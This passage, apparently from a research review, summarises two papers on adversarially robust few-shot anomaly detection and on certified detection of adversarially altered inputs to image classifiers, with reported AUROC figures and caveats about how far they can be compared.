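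*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) starts from large pretrained image models and needs only four example images. It reports AUROCs of 0.936, 0.843 and 0.733 on three collections of product images under attacks of size 0.25. These figures were measured against one particular attack and come with no certificate. They are also not directly comparable with OCSDF's, because defects in otherwise identical products are easier to detect than the difference between cats and dogs.

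*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a Lipschitz margin to detect inputs that an attacker has altered. This differs from detecting novelty, since an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, while an unaltered photograph of an unknown animal is novel but contains no attack.
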